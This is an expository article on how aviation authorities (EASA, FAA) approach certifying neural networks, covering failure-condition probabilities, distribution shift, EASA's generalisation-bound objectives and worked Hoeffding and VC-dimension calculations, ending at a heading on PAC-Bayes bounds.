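# Generalisation guarantees for neural networks in aviation when flight data differ from training data

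## How aircraft software is approved and why trained networks are different

Before an airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority has to accept that its software is safe. This is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both have decades of experience with software that programmers write line by line. Manufacturers now also want to install neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A network can learn to find runways, for instance, from many thousands of photographs in which people have marked the runway. It will still make some errors, and its error rate in service is hard to predict, especially when the scenes in front of the aircraft differ from those in the photographs. A generalisation guarantee is a mathematical upper bound on this unknown error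 rate.

### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion figure

Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Engineers therefore start by listing the aircraft's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped working or produced a wrong output, which Rushby notes is often worse than no output. Each bad outcome is called a *failure condition*, and its severity determines how rare it must be.

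| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
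| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The probabilities come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, which is guidance on complying with the regulations and has no legal force of its own. The letters are design assurance levels (DALs), which set how rigorously a company must develop the software behind the function.

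The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour limits how often any one catastrophic failure condition may occur. The rate is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes fly. People often mistake it for an accident rate for the aircraft or a reliability figure for a computer or program inside it. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

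Under FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the catastrophic condition can occur.

The FAA mostly doesn't let applicants discount the risk of failing in fog by the rarity of fog, which matters a good deal for neural networks. For a condition that the aeroplane's design covers, such as flight in cloud or a landing in very low visibility, the analyst should usually set the probability of meeting it to 1. The circular lists some conditions for which an applicant may use a smaller, agreed probability. A failure that can happen only in one phase of flight should meet the limit in that phase, rather than being averaged over the whole flight.

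### Software gets a level and no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit fails from experience with many copies of it. Software does not wear out, but it fails when an input exposes a mistake that has been in every copy from the start. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple device by exhaustive testing, but a complex device has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

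Aircraft software is usually approved by showing that it complies with DO-178C, which the standards association RTCA published in December 2011. According to Holloway's *Explicate '78* (2015), compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, was the primary route to approval for airliner software for about two decades.

DO-178C centres on a chain of records that links each software requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the results. Tracing from requirements to code gives evidence that the code does everything it should, and tracing from code to requirements exposes code that no requirement calls for. At level A, developers must also derive their tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly those tests exercise each decision in the code. Rushby points out that this usefully pushes developers to write detailed requirements, because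 the tests can cover the code's branches only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code.

Higher software levels require more of this work. Rushby counted 66 objectives for level A in DO-178B, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. People independent of the development team must carry out some of them. Level A has only one more objective than level B, although its tolerable probability of failure is a hundred times lower.

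DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, and that safety analysts cannot use rates based on levels. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), since replaced by the 2024 edition, had already given the reason, which is that nobody can feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing. Safety analyses therefore use numerical failure rates for hardware but only a letter level for software.

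Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can justify a lower tolerated rate of failure, which he calls a conundrum. One answer, which he traces to Strigini, Littlewood and others, is that the evidence supports a claim that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. No one can be sure that a real program is perfect, but the claim is coherent, and more checking makes it more probable.

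### What changes when the behaviour comes from examples

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In *supervised* learning, developers supply examples with correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to those answers. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on *static* networks, whose weights stay fixed after training. A network that kept learning in flight would change after the authority had examined it.

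In a runway detector, for example, a camera photographs the scene ahead during the approach, and the network locates the four runway corners in the picture. A computer then works out the aircraft's position from these corners and the runway's known geometry. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

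The chain of records is easy to produce for the code that runs a network. This code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and its developers can write requirements for that loop, trace them, and run every line with a handful of images. This shows that the arithmetic is right. But the same code with different weights would detect different objects, so whether the detector finds a runway in haze depends on the weights.

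*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives several reasons why developers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements. There are often millions of weights, and different inputs activate different subsets, so nobody can isolate what a single weight contributes. Unlike the constants in a hand-designed controller, the weights do not derive from physics or from requirements. The intermediate quantities that a deep network computes also have no evident meaning that an engineer could match to a specification. Developers can trace the weights to the training data, so EASA's objectives for such systems ask for evidence about the data as well as the code.

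Exhaustive testing is impractical for software that takes camera images as input. DO-178C lists it as an alternative method, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). But even for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size that Valentin and colleagues use, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

The perfection argument also fails, because the developers of a runway detector know that it gets some of their own test images wrong. They therefore need to know its error rate. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that, because machine learning has a random element, existing standards such as DO-178C do not properly address the new kinds of error and certification needs a rigorous probabilistic assessment.

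This matters less at the low end of the scale. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a network can meet the level D objectives largely as written, since only a limited subset applies at that level. However, level D covers minor failure conditions, and a landing aid will usually need a higher level. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class "runway not detected" as major, hence level C, and allow it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The FAA's limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵, but per flight hour. They can justify a class this low because their network does not operate the controls and because conventional systems bound and monitor its output. They must then follow a development process that fits the level and compute the probability that the network fails. DO-178C has no counterpart to the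 second task, which the statistical bounds derived in later sections attempt to address.

An error on one image is not by itself a failure condition, even if its probability is known. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second over a two-minute approach, or 1,200 images, and misses the runway in one image out of a thousand. If the misses are spread out, it will miss about one image per approach, and a system that follows the runway from frame to frame may be unaffected. The same average rate could also come from rare thirty-second blocks of misses when aircraft fly into haze, and the crew would then lose the function. A safety analyst therefore needs to know whether errors cluster in particular conditions, as well as the average error rate.

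Runway detection is one of four functions that recur in research on certifying airborne networks. In taxiway centreline tracking, a network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the painted line and at what angle, so that the steering can correct it. In visual traffic detection, the network finds other aircraft in camera images. In collision avoidance, it receives a few numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft instead of an image, and returns an advisory such as a turn to the left. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With so few inputs, a complete check of the network is conceivable.

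### Data sets, distributions and shift

A company developing a runway detector might collect images of runway approaches, most of them in clear daylight, and divide them into three sets. The learning algorithm uses the *training set* to adjust the weights. The developers use the *validation set* to compare versions of the network and choose settings such as the number of layers. The *test set* is held back until the end, when it gives an estimate of the error on images not used in development. Durand and colleagues want a separate quality or certification team to hold the test set, so that the developers cannot fit the network to it, knowingly or not.

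A *distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur. In the company's collection, images taken at clear noon are common, images with haze are uncommon, images taken at dusk are rare, and most of the world's airports do not appear. If the company randomly divides its images into training and test sets, both sets share this distribution, so the test error estimates the error under this distribution only.

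An invented example shows how much that restriction can matter. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of clear-daylight images and 8% of images taken in haze or at dusk, which make up a tenth of the test set. The test error is 1.7%. If an airline then uses the detector through a winter in which haze and dusk account for half of the images, the error rises to 4.5% even though the network is unchanged.

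*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the development data and that of the data encountered in service. The winter example is *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. If x is the image and y is the true positions of the corners, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not, because haze hides the corners without moving them.

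Other shifts change the correct output. When an image shows two parallel runways, the correct output depends on which one the aircraft is about to land on. If the company's own flights nearly always landed on the left runway and the airline mostly lands on the right, the same image now has a different correct output, and giving more weight to some of the old images will not fix this. Valentin and colleagues had to resolve a similar ambiguity, between left, right and centre runways, before they could train their network.

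The company could easily calculate the 4.5% because it had some images of haze and dusk. It has few or no images of an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, one that the development distribution would produce rarely or never. Examples might be a runway under snow, or a desert runway when all the training airports were among green fields. The detector may still work well on these, since runways have much the same shape everywhere, but it may instead have learned to rely on the contrast between asphalt and grass. Valentin and colleagues stress that test data alone are often not enough to tell whether a network has learned a general rule or relies on a coincidence in its data. They name haze, lighting and colour grading as features that can lower the training error without carrying over to new scenes.

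Developers limit the range of situations they must account for by writing an *operational design domain* (ODD), a list of the conditions and parameter ranges in which the network is meant to work. For the runway detector, it might specify distances from 500 metres to 6 kilometres, visibility above 5 kilometres, the sun at or above the horizon, and paved runways at least 30 metres wide. Durand and colleagues want the ODD to include the expected proportion of each condition too, which would make it close to a probability distribution.

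The data may not cover every condition the ODD permits, though. An ODD that permits haze and dusk also permits haze at dusk, and the company may have no pictures of that combination. The aircraft would then be inside its approved conditions while the network received an OOD input. The expected proportions also don't settle which error rate the safety analysis should use. The FAA wrote its rule about setting probabilities to 1 with conventional systems in mind, but if it applies the same rule to a detector whose ODD includes haze and dusk, the analysis would have to start from the 8% error rate rather than the 1.7%.

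## What certification documents ask about generalisation

Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet adopted general rules on how well a neural network must generalise, but EASA has published detailed guidance. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2). Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the current version, Issue 02, to 6 March 2024. The concept paper lists numbered objectives and follows most of them with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept as evidence.

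The concept paper has no legal force. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and warns that it offers no assurance of final approval. The objectives take effect through individual projects. For example, after companies proposed to build neural networks into their systems, EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). This is a *special condition*, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not adequately cover. It requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue.

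Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only applications with no learned components at DAL A or B. The highest level available is therefore C, which Durand and colleagues gave their runway detector in an illustrative analysis. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service. It restricts unsupervised learning, which uses training data not labelled with correct answers, to level D and its equivalents, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for it.

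### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They write requirements in increasing detail down the left arm, build the item at the bottom, and verify it against the requirements up the right arm. EASA adds a V for learning, making a W. In the first V, developers define and collect the data, train the network and test it. In the second, they convert the trained network into the *inference model*, EASA's term for the program that will run on the aircraft's computer, and test that too. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from an EASA research project on approving machine learning, includes a diagram that lays the W over the conventional V and the safety assessment.

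| Step | Main objectives | What the applicant provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | DA-02 to DA-04 | The ODD and quality requirements for the data |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Separate training, validation and test sets, checked against those requirements |
| Learning management | LM-02, LM-04 | Acceptable levels for the network's metrics; generalisation bounds |
| Training | LM-05 to LM-07 | The trained network and the records of its training |
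| Verification of the trained network | LM-09 to LM-14 | Test error, stability, robustness, and a check of the bounds |
| Implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | The inference model |
| Verification of the inference model | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Test error, stability and robustness again |
| Closing checks | DM-08, LM-16 | Confirmation that the ODD and data were appropriate and the verification complete |

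Generalisation bounds appear before training (LM-04) and again after it (LM-14), when the applicant checks them against the test set. An applicant can state a bound on the generalisation gap before training because some bounds depend only on the type of network, the amount of data and the chosen confidence.

Developers may repeat parts of this process several times, for example by returning to the data or the learning settings and training again if the test reveals a weakness. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new, independent one. Because they have used the test results to make a design choice, the next network may score better on the old test set than on new data. For a runway detector, a new test set could mean another flight campaign.

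### LM-04 and the missing number

Under Objective LM-04, the applicant should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". In the accompanying text, EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the network's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound limits this gap to less than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. EASA does not require specific values for ε or δ.

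Under EASA's LM-02, the applicant records the requirements for the learning process, including acceptable levels of stability and robustness and the expected performance on each data set. EASA leaves the applicant to define and document the acceptable levels, which it says generally depend on the use case.

The size of ε has to come from the safety assessment. Suppose the assessment allows a runway detector to miss the runway in 2% of images, and the network misses it in 1.5% of the training images. The bound is useful only if ε is at most 0.5 percentage points. If the network missed the runway in 1.9% of the training images, ε could be at most 0.1 percentage points.

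It is less clear how to choose δ. The limits in a safety assessment are probabilities per flight hour, whereas δ is the probability that the company, by chance, drew a data set for which the bound is false. The bound would then be false for every aircraft carrying the network, on every flight. EASA's text on LM-04 does not explain how to combine these two kinds of probability.

EASA also cites a classical bound that grows with the network's complexity, but acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests computing bounds in the testing phase until sharper ones are available. Test-phase bounds do not depend on the network's complexity, but they require a large test set in addition to the training set.

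### Checking the bound and using the test result

LM-14 requires the applicant to verify the LM-04 bounds on the test set. EASA's anticipated means of compliance states only that the applicant should record evidence that the bounds are valid. A test can expose a badly wrong bound, but a single test set gives little information about δ, because δ concerns the many data sets the applicant might have drawn.

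If an applicant follows EASA's suggestion and computes the bound from the test set, checking the bound against the same test set would be circular. A second, independent test set would make the check meaningful but would take considerable resources.

A bound can pass this check and still fail in service, which is the larger problem for aviation. Suppose the company states that the gap will be below 0.5 percentage points. Its detector misses the runway in 1.5% of the training images and 1.7% of the test images, so the company records the 0.2-point gap as evidence for LM-14. During the airline's hazy winter, the error rises to 4.5%. The gap is now 3 points, or six times ε, even though the calculation was correct. EASA defines the probability over data sets drawn from the input space, and the winter images come from a different distribution.

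Under LM-09, the applicant measures the trained network's performance on the test set, passes the result to the safety assessment, and explains any difference between the safety assessment's metrics and those used for LM-04. Such differences are likely, because a bound might apply to errors on single images while the safety assessment uses the number of losses of the function. Under IMP-08, the applicant repeats the measurement with the inference model, because converting the network for the aircraft's hardware can slightly change its outputs.

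### Data that match the operation

EASA deals with most of the risk of distribution shift through its data objectives. It calls assessing the data's completeness and representativeness a prerequisite for deriving generalisation bounds. Under DA-04 the applicant writes requirements for both, and under DM-07 the applicant verifies the data against them.

A data set is complete if it covers the requirements and the ODD. EASA defines representative data as data sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space, but it does not specify which distribution is right. The runway company could use the conditions of an average year, the conditions of a bad winter, or an even spread across the ODD. This choice alone can change the detector's measured error from 1.7% to 4.5%.

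EASA lists several methods for checking the data, from counting the examples in each region of the ODD to statistical tests, but it doesn't present any of them as sufficient. Drawing on the MLEAP project, it expects applicants to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and, usually, extensive expert work. It notes that nobody can codify every possible background in images. It also asks applicants to set the requirements for a checking method before choosing one, so that they don't pick whichever favours their data.

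The errors EASA wants applicants to look for include some that would directly cause a shift, such as using different cameras in development and in service or collecting all the data from a single source. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Ideally, it consists of real data, with synthetic data added for situations such as the edge of the flight envelope.

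Near the end of the process, the applicant returns to the data to check, under DM-08, whether the ODD was well defined and whether the test set covers all of it with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Under LM-16, the applicant also confirms that it evaluated the network's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. This check would reveal the gap if a company's ODD permitted haze at dusk but its data contained no such images.

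Covering only pairs is a compromise, however. An ODD with ten parameters of three ranges each would have 405 pairs of ranges to cover but 59,049 complete combinations. The company could test haze at dusk, haze over a wet runway, and a wet runway at dusk without ever testing all three conditions together.

EASA also covers changes after approval. For example, if a company wants to use a function approved for one airport at another, the applicant must address variations in the ODD, collect data for them, and meet LM-04, LM-09 and LM-14 again, so the old bound does not simply carry over. EASA also expects operators and developers to have practices for detecting *model drift*, in which the operating environment gradually diverges from the training data.

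### Stability, robustness and out-of-distribution tests

EASA has separate objectives for failures on individual inputs, which average performance on representative data can hide. Under LM-12 the applicant verifies the *stability* of the trained network, meaning that small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, do not unacceptably affect the output. The verification has to cover the whole ODD, including its edges and corners, and the size of the disturbances should be representative of the ODD.

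LM-13 covers *robustness* in adverse conditions. EASA expects three groups of tests:

- difficult cases within the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera system;
- OOD cases;
- "adversarial" cases, which do not come from the requirements but may upset the network's expected behaviour.

An engineer might, for instance, use an optimisation program to search for small image changes that make the detector miss the runway. EASA considers mathematical proof methods promising for this objective but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations, which cover only the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

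The applicant repeats the stability tests on the inference model under IMP-09 and the robustness tests, again including OOD cases, under IMP-10. None of these objectives contains a pass mark, and, unlike in LM-09, EASA does not explicitly ask for the results to go into the safety assessment as a failure rate. Such a rate would be hard to derive from OOD tests, because a team that tests a detector on photographs of a hundred snow-covered runways learns how it performs on snow but not how often snow will occur in service. Under DA-02 the applicant must therefore also write requirements for detecting OOD inputs and for monitoring whether the aircraft is still within the ODD.

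### Proposed Issue 03

EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for a ten-week comment period ending on 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent.

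The main change for generalisation is a division of LM-04, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They work at the German Aerospace Center and compared the two issues to see how their own method, which pairs a small network with a table of corrections, would fare. They map the objectives as follows:

| Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
| --- | --- |
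| LM-04, provide generalisation bounds | S-LM-06 (a priori) and SU-LM-14 (a posteriori) |
| LM-14, verify the bounds | SU-LM-14 |
| LM-09, test performance | SU-LM-10 |
| LM-12, stability | SU-LM-12 |
| LM-13, robustness | SU-LM-13 |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10, stability and robustness of the inference model | SU-IMP-07 |

An a priori bound comes from theory, before anyone tests the network, and an a posteriori bound comes from evidence about the finished network. Separating the two would remove some of the circularity in Issue 02, because a bound computed from test data would have its own objective. The prefixes S and U probably stand for supervised and unsupervised learning, in which case the a priori objective would apply only to supervised learning.

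The split could also be a problem for developers of large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that theoretical bounds are still too loose for such networks to satisfy S-LM-06, however well the networks do on SU-LM-14. How serious the problem is will depend on what evidence EASA accepts for the a priori objective and how far it relaxes that objective at lower assurance levels.

EASA may still change the wording, and Christensen and colleagues put off a full comparison until the document is final. In early December 2026, EASA's consultation page still had only the proposed version, so the agency had apparently not published the final issue.

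### From guidance to regulation

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into formal rules, largely because of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02 of the concept paper. The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025).

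In the notice, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. They are meant to support the aviation domains named in the AI Act first, and possibly others later. Since the work starts from Issue 02, its provisions on generalisation are probably based on LM-04 and the related objectives. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and prevent continuous learning in safety-related ones, as the concept paper already does.

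The notice is only a proposal, so applicants do not have to comply with it. It is also generic, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to bring the framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. Comments on the first notice closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

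### A joint industry standard

Authorities usually recognise industry standards as a way of complying with their rules, as both EASA and the FAA do with DO-178C. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a draft with its own W-shaped process and version of learning assurance.

They expected publication in mid-2026 and said the first release would cover only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. The standard may be late, since Christensen and colleagues still call it forthcoming in a paper that appeared in August 2026, although they may have written that passage some months earlier.

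EASA was worried that the draft standard would not be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft dealt mostly with the development process and too little with the finished network.

### The American approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "top-down" and the American one "bottom-up". EASA writes general objectives first and then applies them to projects, while the FAA begins with individual projects and plans to generalise from them. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out this approach, and contains principles rather than certification requirements. The FAA intends to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, to start with low-criticality functions, and to approve only networks that stay fixed in service. When a project raises something new, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of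 compliance in an *issue paper*.

The FAA has told industry at technical meetings that it expects requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the finished network. Most have a rough European equivalent.

| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Nearest EASA objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | LM-05, LM-09 |
| Behaviour | Intended outputs inside the ODD and unintended outputs outside it | LM-10, LM-13 |
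| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error when the network makes predictions | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | LM-04, through δ |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Development data cover all valid inputs | DM-07, DM-08 |

A European applicant also has to document how the network was developed, including its training environment and the reproducibility of its training. Error estimates from independent tests best suit the FAA's emphasis on the finished network, since they do not depend on how the network was trained. A bound based on the training data and the network's complexity fits EASA's emphasis on the learning process better.

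The FAA's definition of behaviour does not identify every shift from the training data. If the ODD permits haze at dusk, the FAA would count the detector's response to it as intended behaviour, even if the company has no images of that combination. The company's lack of evidence for that response would show up only under the data completeness requirement.

In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, an engineer who described a Collins Aerospace project, argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. This is reasonable for a function with a few numerical inputs, because tests can cover most of the inputs it will receive, but it is harder to apply to a camera system.

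Other American work concerns how to argue that a system is safe. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues base the safety case for an autonomous runway-alignment system on *Overarching Properties*, a few general properties that a system must have and that an applicant can support with whatever evidence suits the technology. NASA, which does research for aviation but does not certify aircraft, has compiled a list of relevant evidence for static networks. One of the list's main concerns is whether the network contributes correctly and consistently to the aircraft's functions, judged against a validated statement of the network's purpose. NASA's suggestions for a certification process using this evidence are preliminary. An applicant could use the list to plan its evidence, but neither the FAA nor EASA requires it.

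### Products that have entered the process

Collins Aerospace has a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The company chose a function at level D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. This agreement comes before approval of a finished product.

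Several examples in EASA's concept paper are research exercises, including a visual landing system studied with the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA only partly applied the guidelines to its examples. Christensen and colleagues also cite studies showing that some learned functions, such as a classifier for runway signs, can fit conventional development processes up to level C, but neither these studies nor EASA's exercises are approvals to fly.

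As of October 2025, no safety-critical AI system had been certified for civil aviation. The closest to certification was Daedalean's camera-based traffic detection, which became two products, PilotEye (developed with the avionics maker Avidyne) and Ailumina Vista. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in the second half of 2025 that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of the year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later reported that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. CAPA does not name the system, but the description fits Daedalean's.

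Both dates have passed, and it is unclear whether EASA has approved the system. An approval would help other applicants if it revealed the values of ε and δ that EASA accepted, because the concept paper gives none.

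## Bounds computed from the training data and the model

EASA's objective LM-04 leaves the applicant to find a bound. EASA refers applicants to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates a model's error on its training examples to its error on new ones. The applicant can compute the theory's bounds from the training data and network it already has, without extra flights to collect images. But for networks of the size that companies use on camera images, most of these bounds are too large to be useful.

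### What the bound promises

The theory compares two averages. The in-sample error, E_in, is the network's average error on its N training examples, which the developers can compute. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is its average error over the whole distribution that produced those examples, which nobody can compute because nobody has every possible image. In EASA's notation, the generalisation gap is

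G = |E_out − E_in|,

and a generalisation bound has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

The probability is over the training sets of size N that the applicant might have drawn. If a thousand companies each collected 100,000 runway images from the same distribution, trained a detector and stated a bound with δ = 5%, on average at most fifty of the bounds would be false. The companies with false bounds could not tell from their own training data.

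Both errors are averages, so a bound can hold even if the detector always fails in some rare condition. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), the MLEAP project's final report, makes the same point about inputs near the boundary between two answers.

### One network, then many

Suppose first that the network existed before anyone collected the images. Each image is then like a toss of a biased coin. The detector misses the runway with an unknown probability E_out, and E_in is the share of misses among N tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that share can stray:

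P(|E_out − E_in| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

In the earlier example, ε could be at most 0.5 percentage points. With 100,000 images, the right-hand side is then 2·exp(−5), or about 1.3%. Solving for ε gives √(ln(2/δ) / 2N), which is 0.43 points for δ = 5%. Neither result depends on the size of the network.

This reasoning does not apply to training images, because the training algorithm chose the weights to do well on those images. A program that simply stored every training image with its answer would have a training error of zero but would be useless on a new approach. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to images that were not used in training, and the test-set bounds in the next section rely on this.

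To use the training images, the mathematician has to allow for the choice. Suppose the algorithm picks one of M candidate networks, all fixed in advance. For each candidate, the chance that the images are misleading by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), so the chance that they mislead about at least one candidate is at most M times as large. This step is the *union bound*, and it gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N).

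The result holds for all the candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks. ε grows slowly with M, because it depends only on the logarithm of M. With 100,000 images, a thousand candidates raise ε from 0.43 to 0.73 points. The runway company can allow at most 0.5 points, which limits it to three candidates.

Training a network selects one of its possible weight settings. A network with 1,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2^32,000 settings, which makes ε 33 percentage points. With five million weights, ε is about 2,350 points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a bound that large rules out no possible error rate. Researchers call such bounds *vacuous*.

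The MLEAP Consortium rejected using a bound of this kind, by Kawaguchi and colleagues, to compare models on a validation set. It reasoned that the set of candidates is effectively infinite, since changing one weight by a billionth gives a new network. This seems too pessimistic. The theorem lets the candidates depend on the training data, so a team that trains 1,000 networks and then compares them on separate validation images has 1,000 candidates, which adds a small penalty to the bound. This no longer holds if the team uses the validation results to design more candidates, as teams usually do.

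### Measuring a family by its VC dimension

Counting every setting of the weights gives too high a number, because many settings give identical answers on all the images. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of how flexible a family of models is. The *VC dimension* of a family of yes/no classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper (not all in a row) into any two groups, but no four points allow this, so lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Once there are more examples than the VC dimension d, the number of labellings the family can produce grows much more slowly than the number of possible labellings, and training error starts to be informative.

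EASA prints the resulting bound in this form:

G < √( (d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ).

More data tightens the bound, and a more complex family loosens it. For a single unit with a yes/no output, d equals the number of adjustable weights, counting the constant. For networks with several layers, mathematicians know d only within limits, and it grows faster than the number of weights. The table sets d equal to the number of weights, which probably understates d and makes the bounds look tighter than they are. It uses 100,000 training images and δ = 5%. The last column uses the textbook version of Vapnik's bound, which adds 1 to the first logarithm and has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

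| Weights (taken as d) | EASA's formula | Textbook version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 23 points | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 55 points | 63 points |
| 100,000 | 83 points | 130 points |
| 5,000,000 | no value | no value |

EASA's simplified formula is misleading for large networks. With natural logarithms, it never rises much above 86 points, whatever the VC dimension d, so its value never shows that the bound has become vacuous. The textbook version passes 100 points once d exceeds roughly 37% of the number of training examples. Both formulas apply only when there are enough examples relative to d, and at five million weights both require the square root of a negative number. An applicant who put 100,000 weights into EASA's formula might take the resulting 83 points for a weak guarantee, when the fuller calculation gives no guarantee.

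By EASA's formula, the network with 1,000 weights needs about 560 million independent examples to reduce the gap to 0.5 points, and the network with five million weights needs 2.8 trillion. A camera taking ten images a second would need almost 9,000 years to collect 2.8 trillion images.

EASA's view that such bounds are often too large for neural networks comes from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN I), a report it published with Daedalean in 2020. According to Aviation Today (2021), the report nevertheless established that the future use of neural networks in safety-critical avionics was technically feasible. EASA noted when announcing the report that this finding applied to one specific use case under certain assumptions. The report's main product was the W-shaped process.

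The VC bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network in the family, including those that memorise their training images. It does not depend on which weights the algorithm found or how simple the images were. Later bounds are designed to use that information.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

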